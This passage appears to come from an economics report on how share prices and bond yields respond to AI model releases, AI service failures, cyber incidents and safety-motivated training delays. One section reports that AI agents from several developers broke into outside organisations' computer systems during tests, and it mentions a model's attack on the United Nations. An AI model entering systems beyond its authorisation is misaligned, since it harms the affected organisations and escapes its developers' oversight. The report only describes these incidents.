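None of the three explains why yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases were merely less encouraging than the others, rather than discouraging. Metaculus's forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones.

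The bond results are reasonable evidence that investors think AI progress matters for the whole economy. They do not show whether investors welcome it, since either optimism or pessimism could lower yields. They are also of little use for judging whether investors reward the developer that released the model. If the fall in yields of 0.1 percentage points carried over fully to the 9.74% cost of capital that Damodaran used for Anthropic, a dollar of profit ten years away would be worth about 0.9% more. But every company with distant profits would get the same benefit, including a rival that was still testing its model.

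### Which shares gain from a release

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to new model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several developers. There is some evidence that the flat index hides gains at some companies and losses at others.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They ranked listed companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in that use. Over the five days around a frontier developer's release, the companies at the top of the ranking beat those at the bottom by 1.7%. After adjustment for other traits known to affect returns, such as company size and recent performance, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10%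 level. Responses to releases by other developers were weaker.

Many of the winners are customers of AI developers or have no role in building models. Retail, for example, had the most positive exposure of any industry. The top group still beat the bottom group by 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with frontier releases, so much of its advantage built up outside those weeks. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technically skilled than most AI users.

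US bank shares hardly responded. Kerbl, in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, first used Nvidia's share price as a daily indicator of AI news. After allowing for the general market and bitcoin, Kerbl found that a 1% rise in Nvidia went with a 0.002% fall in the shares of 75 US banks. The margin of error rules out an average effect of more than about 0.01% in either direction.

Kerbl's second test is much weaker. It tracks bank shares over the 15 trading days after each of four AI breakthroughs, but the US data end in December 2024, so they cover only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 also came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when the banking crisis was a much stronger reason for bank shares to move. Shares in small European banks did worse than expected after all four events, which Kerbl thinks may reflect an advantage for larger banks in using AI. Neither test measures whether investors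 reward the AI developers themselves.

### DeepSeek R1 and the losses of rivals

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models on tests of reasoning, and it was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much for access to R1 as OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

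*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, examines whether companies likely to use such a model gained value. It covers 3,474 US companies, excluding AI providers and hardware makers. Zhao counts as likely users the 733 companies that mentioned generative AI at least once in their quarterly calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. Between 21 and 28 January, their shares rose about 1.2% more than those of the other companies, after adjustment for market movements, industry and company characteristics. The difference was worth roughly $200 billion in total.

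The gain was larger for small and young companies, which may struggle to pay for AI, and for companies with trade secrets to protect, which can now run a good model without sending data to an outside provider. The gain did not reverse over the following month. But all the companies' returns come from the same few days, just after President Trump's inauguration, so other political or economic news could have favoured the same companies. To check for this, Zhao repeated the test on companies whose managers had talked about tariffs, and on the six trading days before the release, and found no similar gain in either case.

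AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average over the same period. This figure doesn't isolate the penalty for being overtaken, because Zhao's group combines only seven providers, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with every company in two hardware industries. Nvidia, which Zhao counts among the providers, lost 17%, or about $600 billion, on 27 January alone. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained R1 very cheaply, which suggested that developers would need fewer chips. Later analyses questioned that claim, and demand for AI chips did not fall in the following eighteen months, as Taboga notes. An event study measures what investors believed at the time, which may have been wrong.

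The evidence from China is less clear. Li reports in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* that 152 Chinese AI shares had an abnormal return of 3.6% between the release and the twentieth trading day after it. Measured against a different market index, their abnormal return was -4.2%. Li also treats each company's 21 daily figures as independent observations, which makes the results look far more certain than they are. Counting each company once would reduce the ratio of the 3.6% gain to its margin of error from 9.7 to about 2.1, even before accounting for AI shares' tendency to move together.

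### Kimi K3 and the penalty for being overtaken

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a better test of how much a company loses when a rival overtakes it. The model ranked third on a widely used index of model quality, but it was not especially cheap. Running the index's tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as much as on Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Investors therefore learned mainly that there was another strong competitor, rather than that AI would need fewer chips.

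Taboga compares how prices changed around the two releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, so the figures for them come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, a thin market whose prices may not be reliable.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
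| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Z.AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |

These price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. The July figures also cover a period when companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more broadly and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed, so Taboga does not attribute any of those changes to Kimi K3.

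Even so, general market news is unlikely to explain most of Z.AI's loss. A share that normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq would have fallen only about 6%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models in China, barely moved. Z.AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index until Kimi K3 was released, and it had few other businesses when it lost that position. Alibaba and Tencent can make money from AI through their existing products and customers, even if another company has the best model. If the futures prices are reliable, Anthropic's and OpenAI's smaller losses suggest that established American developers had some protection too.

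A penalty of this size gives a developer that sells little except models a strong reason to hurry. If a month of extra testing adds 5 percentage points to its chance of being overtaken, and being overtaken costs it 35% of its value, the month has an expected cost of 1.75% of the company's value, before counting lost sales. As in the two-developer example, investors could mark the shares down for the delay without objecting to testing.

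The reward for Moonshot AI is harder to measure because the company is private. Within days of the release, it was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong IPO at a valuation of about $30 billion, but that was a target rather than a market price. The jump in MiniMax's shares in December fits the idea that investors reward companies for being ahead, but the company's entry into a share index could also explain it.

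### Punishment for haste or for being behind

Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in February 2023 is an early case in which a hurried release seemed to hurt a developer's share price. Google announced Bard on 6 February, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with promotional material that included a wrong answer about a space telescope. On 7 February, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. The press reported Google's mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day.

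The one-day fall in Alphabet's shares fits two explanations. Investors may have punished Google for carelessness, or they may have taken the mistake as a sign that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and could lose part of its search business. A few more weeks of checking would have protected the share price if investors were reacting to carelessness, but if they feared that Google was behind, the delay in answering Microsoft might have lowered it just as much.

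Shares in Z.AI and MiniMax fell on news of a rival's model, Kimi K3, rather than on a mistake of their own, which gives some support to the second reading. Being behind can apparently be enough to cause a large loss. Showing that investors also punish haste would require a case where a developer was clearly in the lead and its shares fell because it had skipped tests, and the release studies contain none.

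The main limitation of both studies is that they measure the value of news about capability, but not how carefully anyone tested the models. Andrews and Farboodi sort releases by what they meant for the pace of progress, while Borri and colleagues sort them by whether a frontier developer made the model. Both studies would count a strong model the same way whether its developer tested it for six months or six days.

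Adding a measure of testing would help, but outside testers see a model before the public does, and what they learn can reach investors early. The price reaction on the release date would then be smaller for a well-tested model than for an equally capable one that nobody outside the company had seen. An analyst who looked only at the days around the release could wrongly conclude that investors valued the carefully tested model less.

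## What share prices do after AI failures and security incidents

Investors can learn more about a company's carelessness from a failure than from a model release, which mostly shows capability. Share prices after failures therefore help show whether investors punish harm once it has happened. Harm can lower a company's value in two main ways. The company may have to pay fines, compensation and repair costs, and it may lose customers.

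### Failures of AI services

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) reports an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones.

Company size probably explains much of the difference in how far share prices fall. A failure that costs $50 million takes 5% of the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.005% of the value of one worth $1 trillion. A small company is also more likely to depend on the product that failed. A failure that would cripple a start-up could therefore be too small to notice in the daily movement of Alphabet's or Meta's shares, even if investors priced its cost correctly.

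The stronger reaction in recent years is harder to explain. Companies may now earn more of their revenue from AI, so a failure threatens more of that revenue, or investors may have become more alert to failures.

Song and colleagues also found that inaccurate services hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. Inaccurate services are of little use to paying customers, while unfair treatment often hurts people who are not customers, such as job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects. The ranking fits Tsoy's argument that businesses pay to avoid errors that cost them money. Few frontier developers had listed shares at the time of the study, so the results mostly describe other companies that offer AI services.

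In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a far larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% for five US banks and financial services companies shortly after AI incidents.

One company can dominate an average of five. If four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average loss would be 21%. Even without such an outlier, the margin of error is very wide. If the average loss were 21% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error would be 20/√5, or 8.9 points. With only five observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, so it would range from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

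The choice of companies may also exaggerate the effect, because an incident is more likely to be noticed and studied if the share price collapsed afterwards. The five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than companies without AI incidents. The incidents may have weakened them, or they may already have been in trouble, which could explain both worse AI systems and falling shares.

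Durongkadej and colleagues also report that the incidents lowered share prices across the financial industry by 0.13% over three days. If the industry's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 0.5% a day, the average over five separate three-day periods would typically vary by 0.39% by chance, so a 0.13% loss would be far too small to distinguish from noise.

### The record on cyber incidents

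Cyber incidents offer a larger sample for comparison, but an imperfect one, because a hacked company is the victim of an attack, while a developer whose AI model breaks into another company's systems is the source.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, used newswire headlines from 2012 to 2022 to find cyber incidents at listed companies. The average abnormal return was −0.89%, which added up to $277 billion of lost market value. This return looked highly significant with ordinary margins of error, but was no longer statistically significant after two corrections.

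One correction accounts for share prices usually becoming more volatile around an incident, which makes a standard error estimated from calmer earlier trading too small. The other accounts for companies' abnormal returns moving together. If the abnormal returns from N incidents have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average grows by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For 100 incidents with a correlation of only 2%, the factor is 1.73. A loss that was three times its standard error before this correction would be only 1.7 times afterwards, which is below the usual threshold for significance. Failures of AI services also tend to affect similar companies in the same few years, so studies of them need the same corrections.

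Companies that suffered data breaches still lost an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9 billion, and health companies lost 5.2%, or $1.2 billion. Maréchal and colleagues found no evidence that ransomware attacks, in which criminals block a company's systems and demand payment, significantly affected market value.

If share prices were as volatile as the invented developer's in the earlier event-study example, an analyst would need about 50 unrelated incidents for an average loss of 0.89% to be twice its standard error.

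### Whether investors price AI risks in advance

Share prices can also fall before anything goes wrong, if investors start to expect harm. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, test this using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors aware of generative AI's dangers as well as its usefulness. By dangers they mean data breaches, discrimination, misinformation and defective products, rather than catastrophes.

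They measure how well a company manages such risks by its environmental, social and governance (ESG) score from the rating company MSCI, as it stood before the release. Companies with higher scores later suffered fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the score carries some useful information. The sample is listed US companies outside the technology sector, so it covers businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

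The lowest-scoring fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9% from one trading day before the release to ten days after it, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1.0%. After adjustment for industry and company characteristics, the lowest group did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle group, and differences among the better-rated companies were not significant.

The effect was stronger among 211 companies above the median on three measures of exposure to AI: growth in AI-skilled staff, the share of work that AI could do, and the amount of data they held. The social part of the score mattered, especially data privacy and security, but the environmental and governance parts had no significant effect.

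A simplified version of their model shows how a risk can lower a share price before any incident:

value = (yearly cash flow − p × L) / (r + λ).

Suppose a company has a yearly cash flow of $100 million and a 2% chance each year (p) of an incident that costs it $200 million (L). Its expected cash flow is 100 − 0.02 × 200 = $96 million a year. If investors demand an ordinary return (r) of 10%, the company is worth 96 / 0.10 = $960 million. If they begin to demand an extra 0.4 percentage points (λ) for bearing the risk of a sudden large loss, its value falls by 3.8% to 96 / 0.104 = $923 million, although its expected cash flow is unchanged.

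The model also gives a reason why the penalty should fall mainly on the worst-managed companies:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)².

The number z measures how much a company uses AI and s measures how well it manages the risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameter η sets the strength of the effect. Because of the square, raising s from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the risk that AI adds, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes the rest.

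Ceccarelli and Wang think the share prices moved because λ rose. Analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts differently for badly rated and well-rated companies. Options that protect against an extreme fall became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

All the returns come from the same two weeks, so other news that hurt companies with low ESG scores could have produced some of the difference. A second test uses the three days around OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Press reports linked the dismissal to a dispute about safety, and OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days. Companies with low ESG scores again did worse, with returns 0.47 percentage points lower for each standard deviation decrease in the score.

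Ceccarelli and Wang's evidence of a lasting effect is weaker. If investors demand extra return for holding badly rated companies, those companies should earn more in the years without bad news. Among companies highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the badly rated ones and bet against the well-rated ones gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024. After adjustment for common risks, it earned 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or about 20% a year. That is more than a demand for extra return can explain. If investors permanently raised the return they demanded from 10% to 30%, a company with steady cash flow would lose two thirds of its value, not a few percent. Luck or some other cause probably explains most of the gain, and Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have found a new risk factor.

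The event evidence still reasonably supports the view that investors care about AI risks that could cost a company money. The loss L in the model consists of fines, repairs, legal liability and reputational damage, so harm to other people counts only if it leads to one of these.

### The AI agents that entered outside systems

In 2026, four frontier developers disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures, drawing on the Associated Press.

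| Developer | Disclosure | Organisations entered | Share price evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | None, private company |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three, unnamed | None, private until 19 November |
| Meta | 5 August | One, unnamed | −0.09% before the market opened |
| Google | 18 September | Three, unnamed | Alphabet +0.25% after the market closed |

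Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three more organisations. At Meta and Google, the incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a security company, after a mistake gave the models access to the internet.

Meta's shares were down about 53 cents at $588.26 before the New York market opened, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported (*Meta-Aktie stabil*, 2026). This suggests that investors were not rushing to sell. But few people trade at that hour and the figure is not adjusted for the wider market, so it does not rule out a modest loss later in the day.

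Meta's shares moved much more on news about a product. They rose 11.4% on 21 September, after the bank Wells Fargo raised its target for the share price following the launch of Meta's Muse AI assistant, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq index rose 2.26% that day, about 9 percentage points less than Meta. The contrast fits the idea that investors care more about AI revenue than about security incidents. But the break-in was small and harmless, so it should affect the share price less than a successful product anyway.

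The Wall Street Journal reported Google's incidents on a Friday evening. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reported that Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading. On Monday, the first full trading day after the report, the S&P 500 rose 1.49%, and the group of shares that includes both Alphabet and Meta rose 4.16%, helped by Meta's jump. On such a strong day, a penalty of ordinary size would not have shown up as a fall. If Alphabet normally moved one for one with the S&P 500 and investors had marked it down by 1% for the incidents, its shares would still have risen by about 0.5%.

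Google said its Gemini model stopped each intrusion once it detected that the target was a real company, and caused no harm. finanzen.ch's *Alphabet-Aktie im Blick* (2026) reports that Google therefore saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, although it made sure the affected companies knew. If investors accepted this account, they had little reason to expect fines or lost customers.

Investors may also have expected the news. By September, three other developers had disclosed similar incidents, and Meta's had involved the same testing company. A share price reacts only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. If such an incident reduced a developer's value by 1% and investors already thought there was a 60% chance that Google had experienced one, the announcement would lower the price by only another 0.4%.

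The break-ins happened in May and Irregular told Google about them at the end of July, but Google made them public only after the newspaper asked. Investors cannot penalize a company for incidents they don't know about, and Alphabet's shareholders did not know about these for about four months.

OpenAI had no share price, and Taboga's futures prices for the company cover only 15 to 17 July, before it took responsibility for the attack. The next funding talks are no better a test of investors' reaction to the attack, because by then OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

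Some of OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and Nvidia, are publicly traded, but their share prices are a poor proxy for OpenAI's value because each company owns so much else. Suppose a backer worth $4 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $1 trillion. The stake makes up 6.25% of the backer's value, so a 10% fall in the developer's value should lower the backer's shares by only about 0.6%. If the backer's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, a three-day loss must reach 5.2% to be statistically significant. The developer would have to lose 83% of its value to cause a loss that large.

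A backer's share price can also depend more on its business with a developer than on its stake. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and its rivals, while Microsoft sells computing power and software. On 14 September, when safety warnings from the heads of AI companies set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, Nvidia fell 3.36% and Microsoft rose 1.97%, according to finanzen.at's *Schwache Performance in New York* (2026). An analyst could have reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI depending on which backer they chose. A very large fall shared by all the backers would be informative, but its absence is not evidence that OpenAI's own investors were indifferent.

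The wider market's response to AI incidents is also unclear. Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, linked a fall in US shares on 28 September to both the US-Iran war and an OpenAI model's attack on the United Nations.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The 2026 incidents caused too little reported damage to show how investors would react to serious harm to outsiders. Pollution is a better guide because it often harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the market value companies lost after breaking environmental rules with the legal penalties they faced, including fines, damages and clean-up costs.

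The companies lost a significant amount of value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties also lost more. Karpoff and colleagues measure damage to a company's reputation by what is left over:

reputational loss = fall in market value − legal costs.

For environmental violations, this remainder was close to zero. Investors lowered the company's value by roughly what it was likely to have to pay in legal costs, and by little more for lost business.

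The result is different when companies harm the people they deal with. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British financial regulators imposed on listed companies. Reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed third parties. A company fined $10 million for cheating its customers would therefore lose roughly $100 million of market value in total, compared with about $10 million if it had harmed third parties instead.

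The likely reason is that customers can respond directly. Someone cheated by a bank can move to another one, and others who hear about it may do the same. People living downstream of a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw. Maréchal and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), who found that after a data breach, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. Breaches often involve customers' own information, which may explain why they hurt share prices when most other cyber incidents did not.

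These findings suggest that a frontier AI developer's share price will fall much further if its models harm paying customers than if they do the same damage to outsiders. Hugging Face and the unnamed organisations were outsiders in these incidents, no serious damage was reported, and no large penalty was expected. The small price moves at Meta and Alphabet are therefore what we would expect from the pollution findings. We would also expect small moves if investors cared a great deal about outsiders but saw that these ones had come to little harm.

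Harm to outsiders is more likely to worry customers when it comes from an AI agent than when it comes from pollution. If a model breaks into one company, other businesses that give it access to their files and accounts have reason to fear being next. Some may leave, which would create a reputational loss that a polluting factory does not face. Others may see the attack as proof that the model is capable.

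When customers don't react, the effect of an incident on a developer's share price depends heavily on the law. Suppose an agent causes $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and investors see a 10% chance that the developer will have to pay for half of it. The expected bill is $50 million, or 0.003% of the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If the victims were customers and the British ratio applied to that bill, the total loss would be about $500 million. Damage to outsiders would lower the company's value by the same $500 million if investors were certain that a court would make it pay half.

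## What investors did when developers delayed models for safety

A safety delay tests investors' attitude to caution more directly than a release or a failure does, because the developer gives up time and says that safety is the reason. In the most direct case so far, Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Most of the rise probably had causes other than the company's caution.

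### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the stock market opened. Pretraining, the first stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

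Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

The day's price change cannot isolate investors' opinion of the delay, because the essay contained much other news. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones. It was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic was holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. Amodei also asked Congress to make every American frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.

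Investors may also have known about the delay already. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. This was probably the same delay, although Anthropic has not confirmed it. If so, everyone who bought shares in the IPO could have known about it, and the only new information about its length on 30 November was that it had lasted "at least six weeks" rather than "more than a month".

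### The share price before and after

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports a closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, up $14.57, which implies a previous close of $91.88. *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* (Reuters, via CNA) gives the same closing price.

| Date | Closing price | Change |
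|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first day of trading | $97.17 | +17.1% from the IPO price of $83 |
| 20 November | about $88.90 | −8.5% |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | −6.9% over three trading days |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November, delay announced | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +5.0% over two trading days |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% |

The first closing price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the last two from CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The prices for 20 and 25 November are calculated from reported percentage changes, including the 10.98% rise on 27 November in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

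The announcement came in the middle of a rally. By 3 December, the shares had risen for six trading days in a row, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They gained 46% between 25 November and 3 December, and about two fifths of that gain came on the day of the announcement.

### The abnormal return

The Nasdaq rose 1.45% on 30 November. If Anthropic's shares normally moved one for one with the index (a beta of 1), the abnormal return was 15.86 − 1.45, or 14.4%. With a beta of 2 it was 13.0%, and with a beta of 3 it was 11.5%. The general rise in the market therefore cannot explain the jump at any of these betas.

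The harder question is how large a jump has to be before it stands out from the share's normal swings. Anthropic had traded for only six days, which gives five changes from one closing price to the next. Their standard deviation was at least 7%. With so few observations, the usual test at the 95% level requires an abnormal return larger than

2.78 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/5).

At a standard deviation of 7%, the threshold is 21%, well above Anthropic's 14.4%. Part of the early volatility came from the whole market, which fell sharply on 20 November, so the standard deviation of the abnormal returns alone was probably lower. It would have to be below about 4.7% for the jump to be significant.

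Large swings are common soon after a big IPO. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) notes that SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, and that they reached $225.64 on the third day of trading and closed at $137.92 on 30 November. Wall Street as a whole also had its sharpest swings in years that November, mainly because of AI shares, according to Los Angeles Times' *More gains for tech stocks* (2026).

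### Other reasons for the rise

Many AI shares recovered on 30 November. Alphabet gained more than 7%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, gained almost 9% and 6.6%. Compared with the average of these three, Anthropic's advantage shrinks to about 8%. These companies are an imperfect benchmark because Alphabet competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

News about encryption was another possible cause. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though some experts doubted them. CoinGape reports that Anthropic released four papers on the day of the announcement, describing theoretical attacks on two widely used cryptographic algorithms. Investors may have bought the shares because they took this work as a sign that Anthropic's models were very capable. Shares in several cybersecurity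 companies also rose about 13% on 3 December, after Anthropic and seven other companies backed American guidance on stronger encryption, so investors were trading on the subject that week.

There was also talk that Anthropic's revenue in November had beaten expectations (AktienCheck, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic had earlier lost about 4% of its value when it disclosed slower growth in the third quarter, even though investors already expected a weak result. On the same Monday, the investment firm Baird published its first assessment of the shares, with a target price of $125.

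Index funds, which must buy any stock added to their index, may also have pushed up the price. AktienCheck's *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that MSCI added Anthropic to a global index at the close of trading on 30 November, though *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives both that date and 3 December. If the IPO raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, or roughly 7% of its total. When so few shares are available, large compulsory purchases can raise the price considerably.

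The timing of the day's gain gives some support to this explanation. Anthropic's shares opened at $96.71, up 5.3%. By 11:30 a.m. they were at $99.73, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026), so nearly half of the day's gain came later. Investors who cared about the delay could have acted at the open, whereas index funds usually buy near the close. However, shares often fall after a rise caused by index funds alone, and Anthropic's kept rising for at least three more days. More news about encryption came out on those days, so the later rise does not settle the matter.

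### How much six weeks could be worth

The size of the jump is a reason to doubt that the delay caused it. The hypothetical developer described earlier has investors who demand a 10% annual return, and it faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that ends the business. To raise its value by 14%, it would have to cut that chance permanently to about 0.7% a year. A six-week delay is very unlikely to reduce the risk by two thirds in every future year.

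A plausible loss to Anthropic from a six-week delay would have been too small to see, because other news on the day of the announcement could easily have hidden it. If every future profit arrived six weeks later, Anthropic would lose about 1.1% of its value at Damodaran's cost of capital. In Gan's model of the race, a month's delay costs a developer 2.75% of its value, mostly by lowering its odds of winning, so six weeks would cost about 3.8%. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so the loss would be $13 billion to $47 billion.

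The jump makes it unlikely that investors penalized the delay very heavily. If the delay had lowered the shares by 20%, other news would have had to raise them by 45% in one day to produce the closing price. Investors evidently did not treat the delay like the loss of a lead. By comparison, Z.AI had lost 35% of its value around the release of a rival's model in July.

### What investors may have been thinking

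Some investors may have valued the caution itself. Better protection of the weights makes it harder to steal a model that Anthropic has spent a great deal to develop, which protects the owners' money as well as the public. Businesses might also prefer to buy from a developer they consider careful. *Anthropic-Aktie* suggests that investors expected a cautious company to do better under regulation, but it describes this as an interpretation and gives no evidence.

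Others may have expected a law that slows Anthropic's rivals too. In the two-developer example, a delay by one company lowers its value by 9%, while a joint delay raises both companies' values by 2%. Rules might also protect the largest developers from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this objection to the essay, according to Freedom Bunker. But one chief executive's essay can hardly have made a law much more likely. If it raised the chance of a joint delay by 10 percentage points, each company in the example would gain only 0.2%. Investors were also worried about regulation that month. The Los Angeles Times lists the possibility of tougher rules, after the Democrats won November's elections, among the reasons AI shares fell.

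A third possibility is that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, or even benefit it. Anthropic had released new versions of its two leading models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy while they waited. It was also short of compute. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power bought at short notice, which was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. If the delay freed chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers, revenue might rise. Anthropic's shares traded at about 40 times the past year's revenue, and at that ratio an extra $1 billion a year would add about 3% to its value. Neither Anthropic nor the press has said that the delay freed any chips.

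The delay may not have changed Anthropic's plans much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between two training runs. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. Neither offered evidence. Another LessWrong commenter replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out.

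All three explanations could account for a small part of the rise. The rebound in AI shares, the encryption news, the talk about revenue and the buying by index funds are more likely to explain most of it. One day's closing price isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

### OpenAI's pauses and its valuation

OpenAI delayed more of its work than Anthropic did, but it had no share price to show how investors reacted. It paused some training in August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and again in September. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour.

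The next day, Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is 64% more than its previous valuation, $852 billion in March (Your AI Reference, 2026). The increase is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delays, because $1.4 trillion was only an asking price. The increase also covers six months, most of them before the first pause, so it mainly reflects other changes at OpenAI during that time.

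The round had still not closed at the beginning of December. OpenAI had reduced its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, which was 11% less than it had wanted in September but 47% more than its valuation in March. These figures don't show whether investors punished or rewarded the delays, because other events could also have affected the valuation. AI shares fell heavily in November, OpenAI was making large losses, and the company put off its IPO until 2027.

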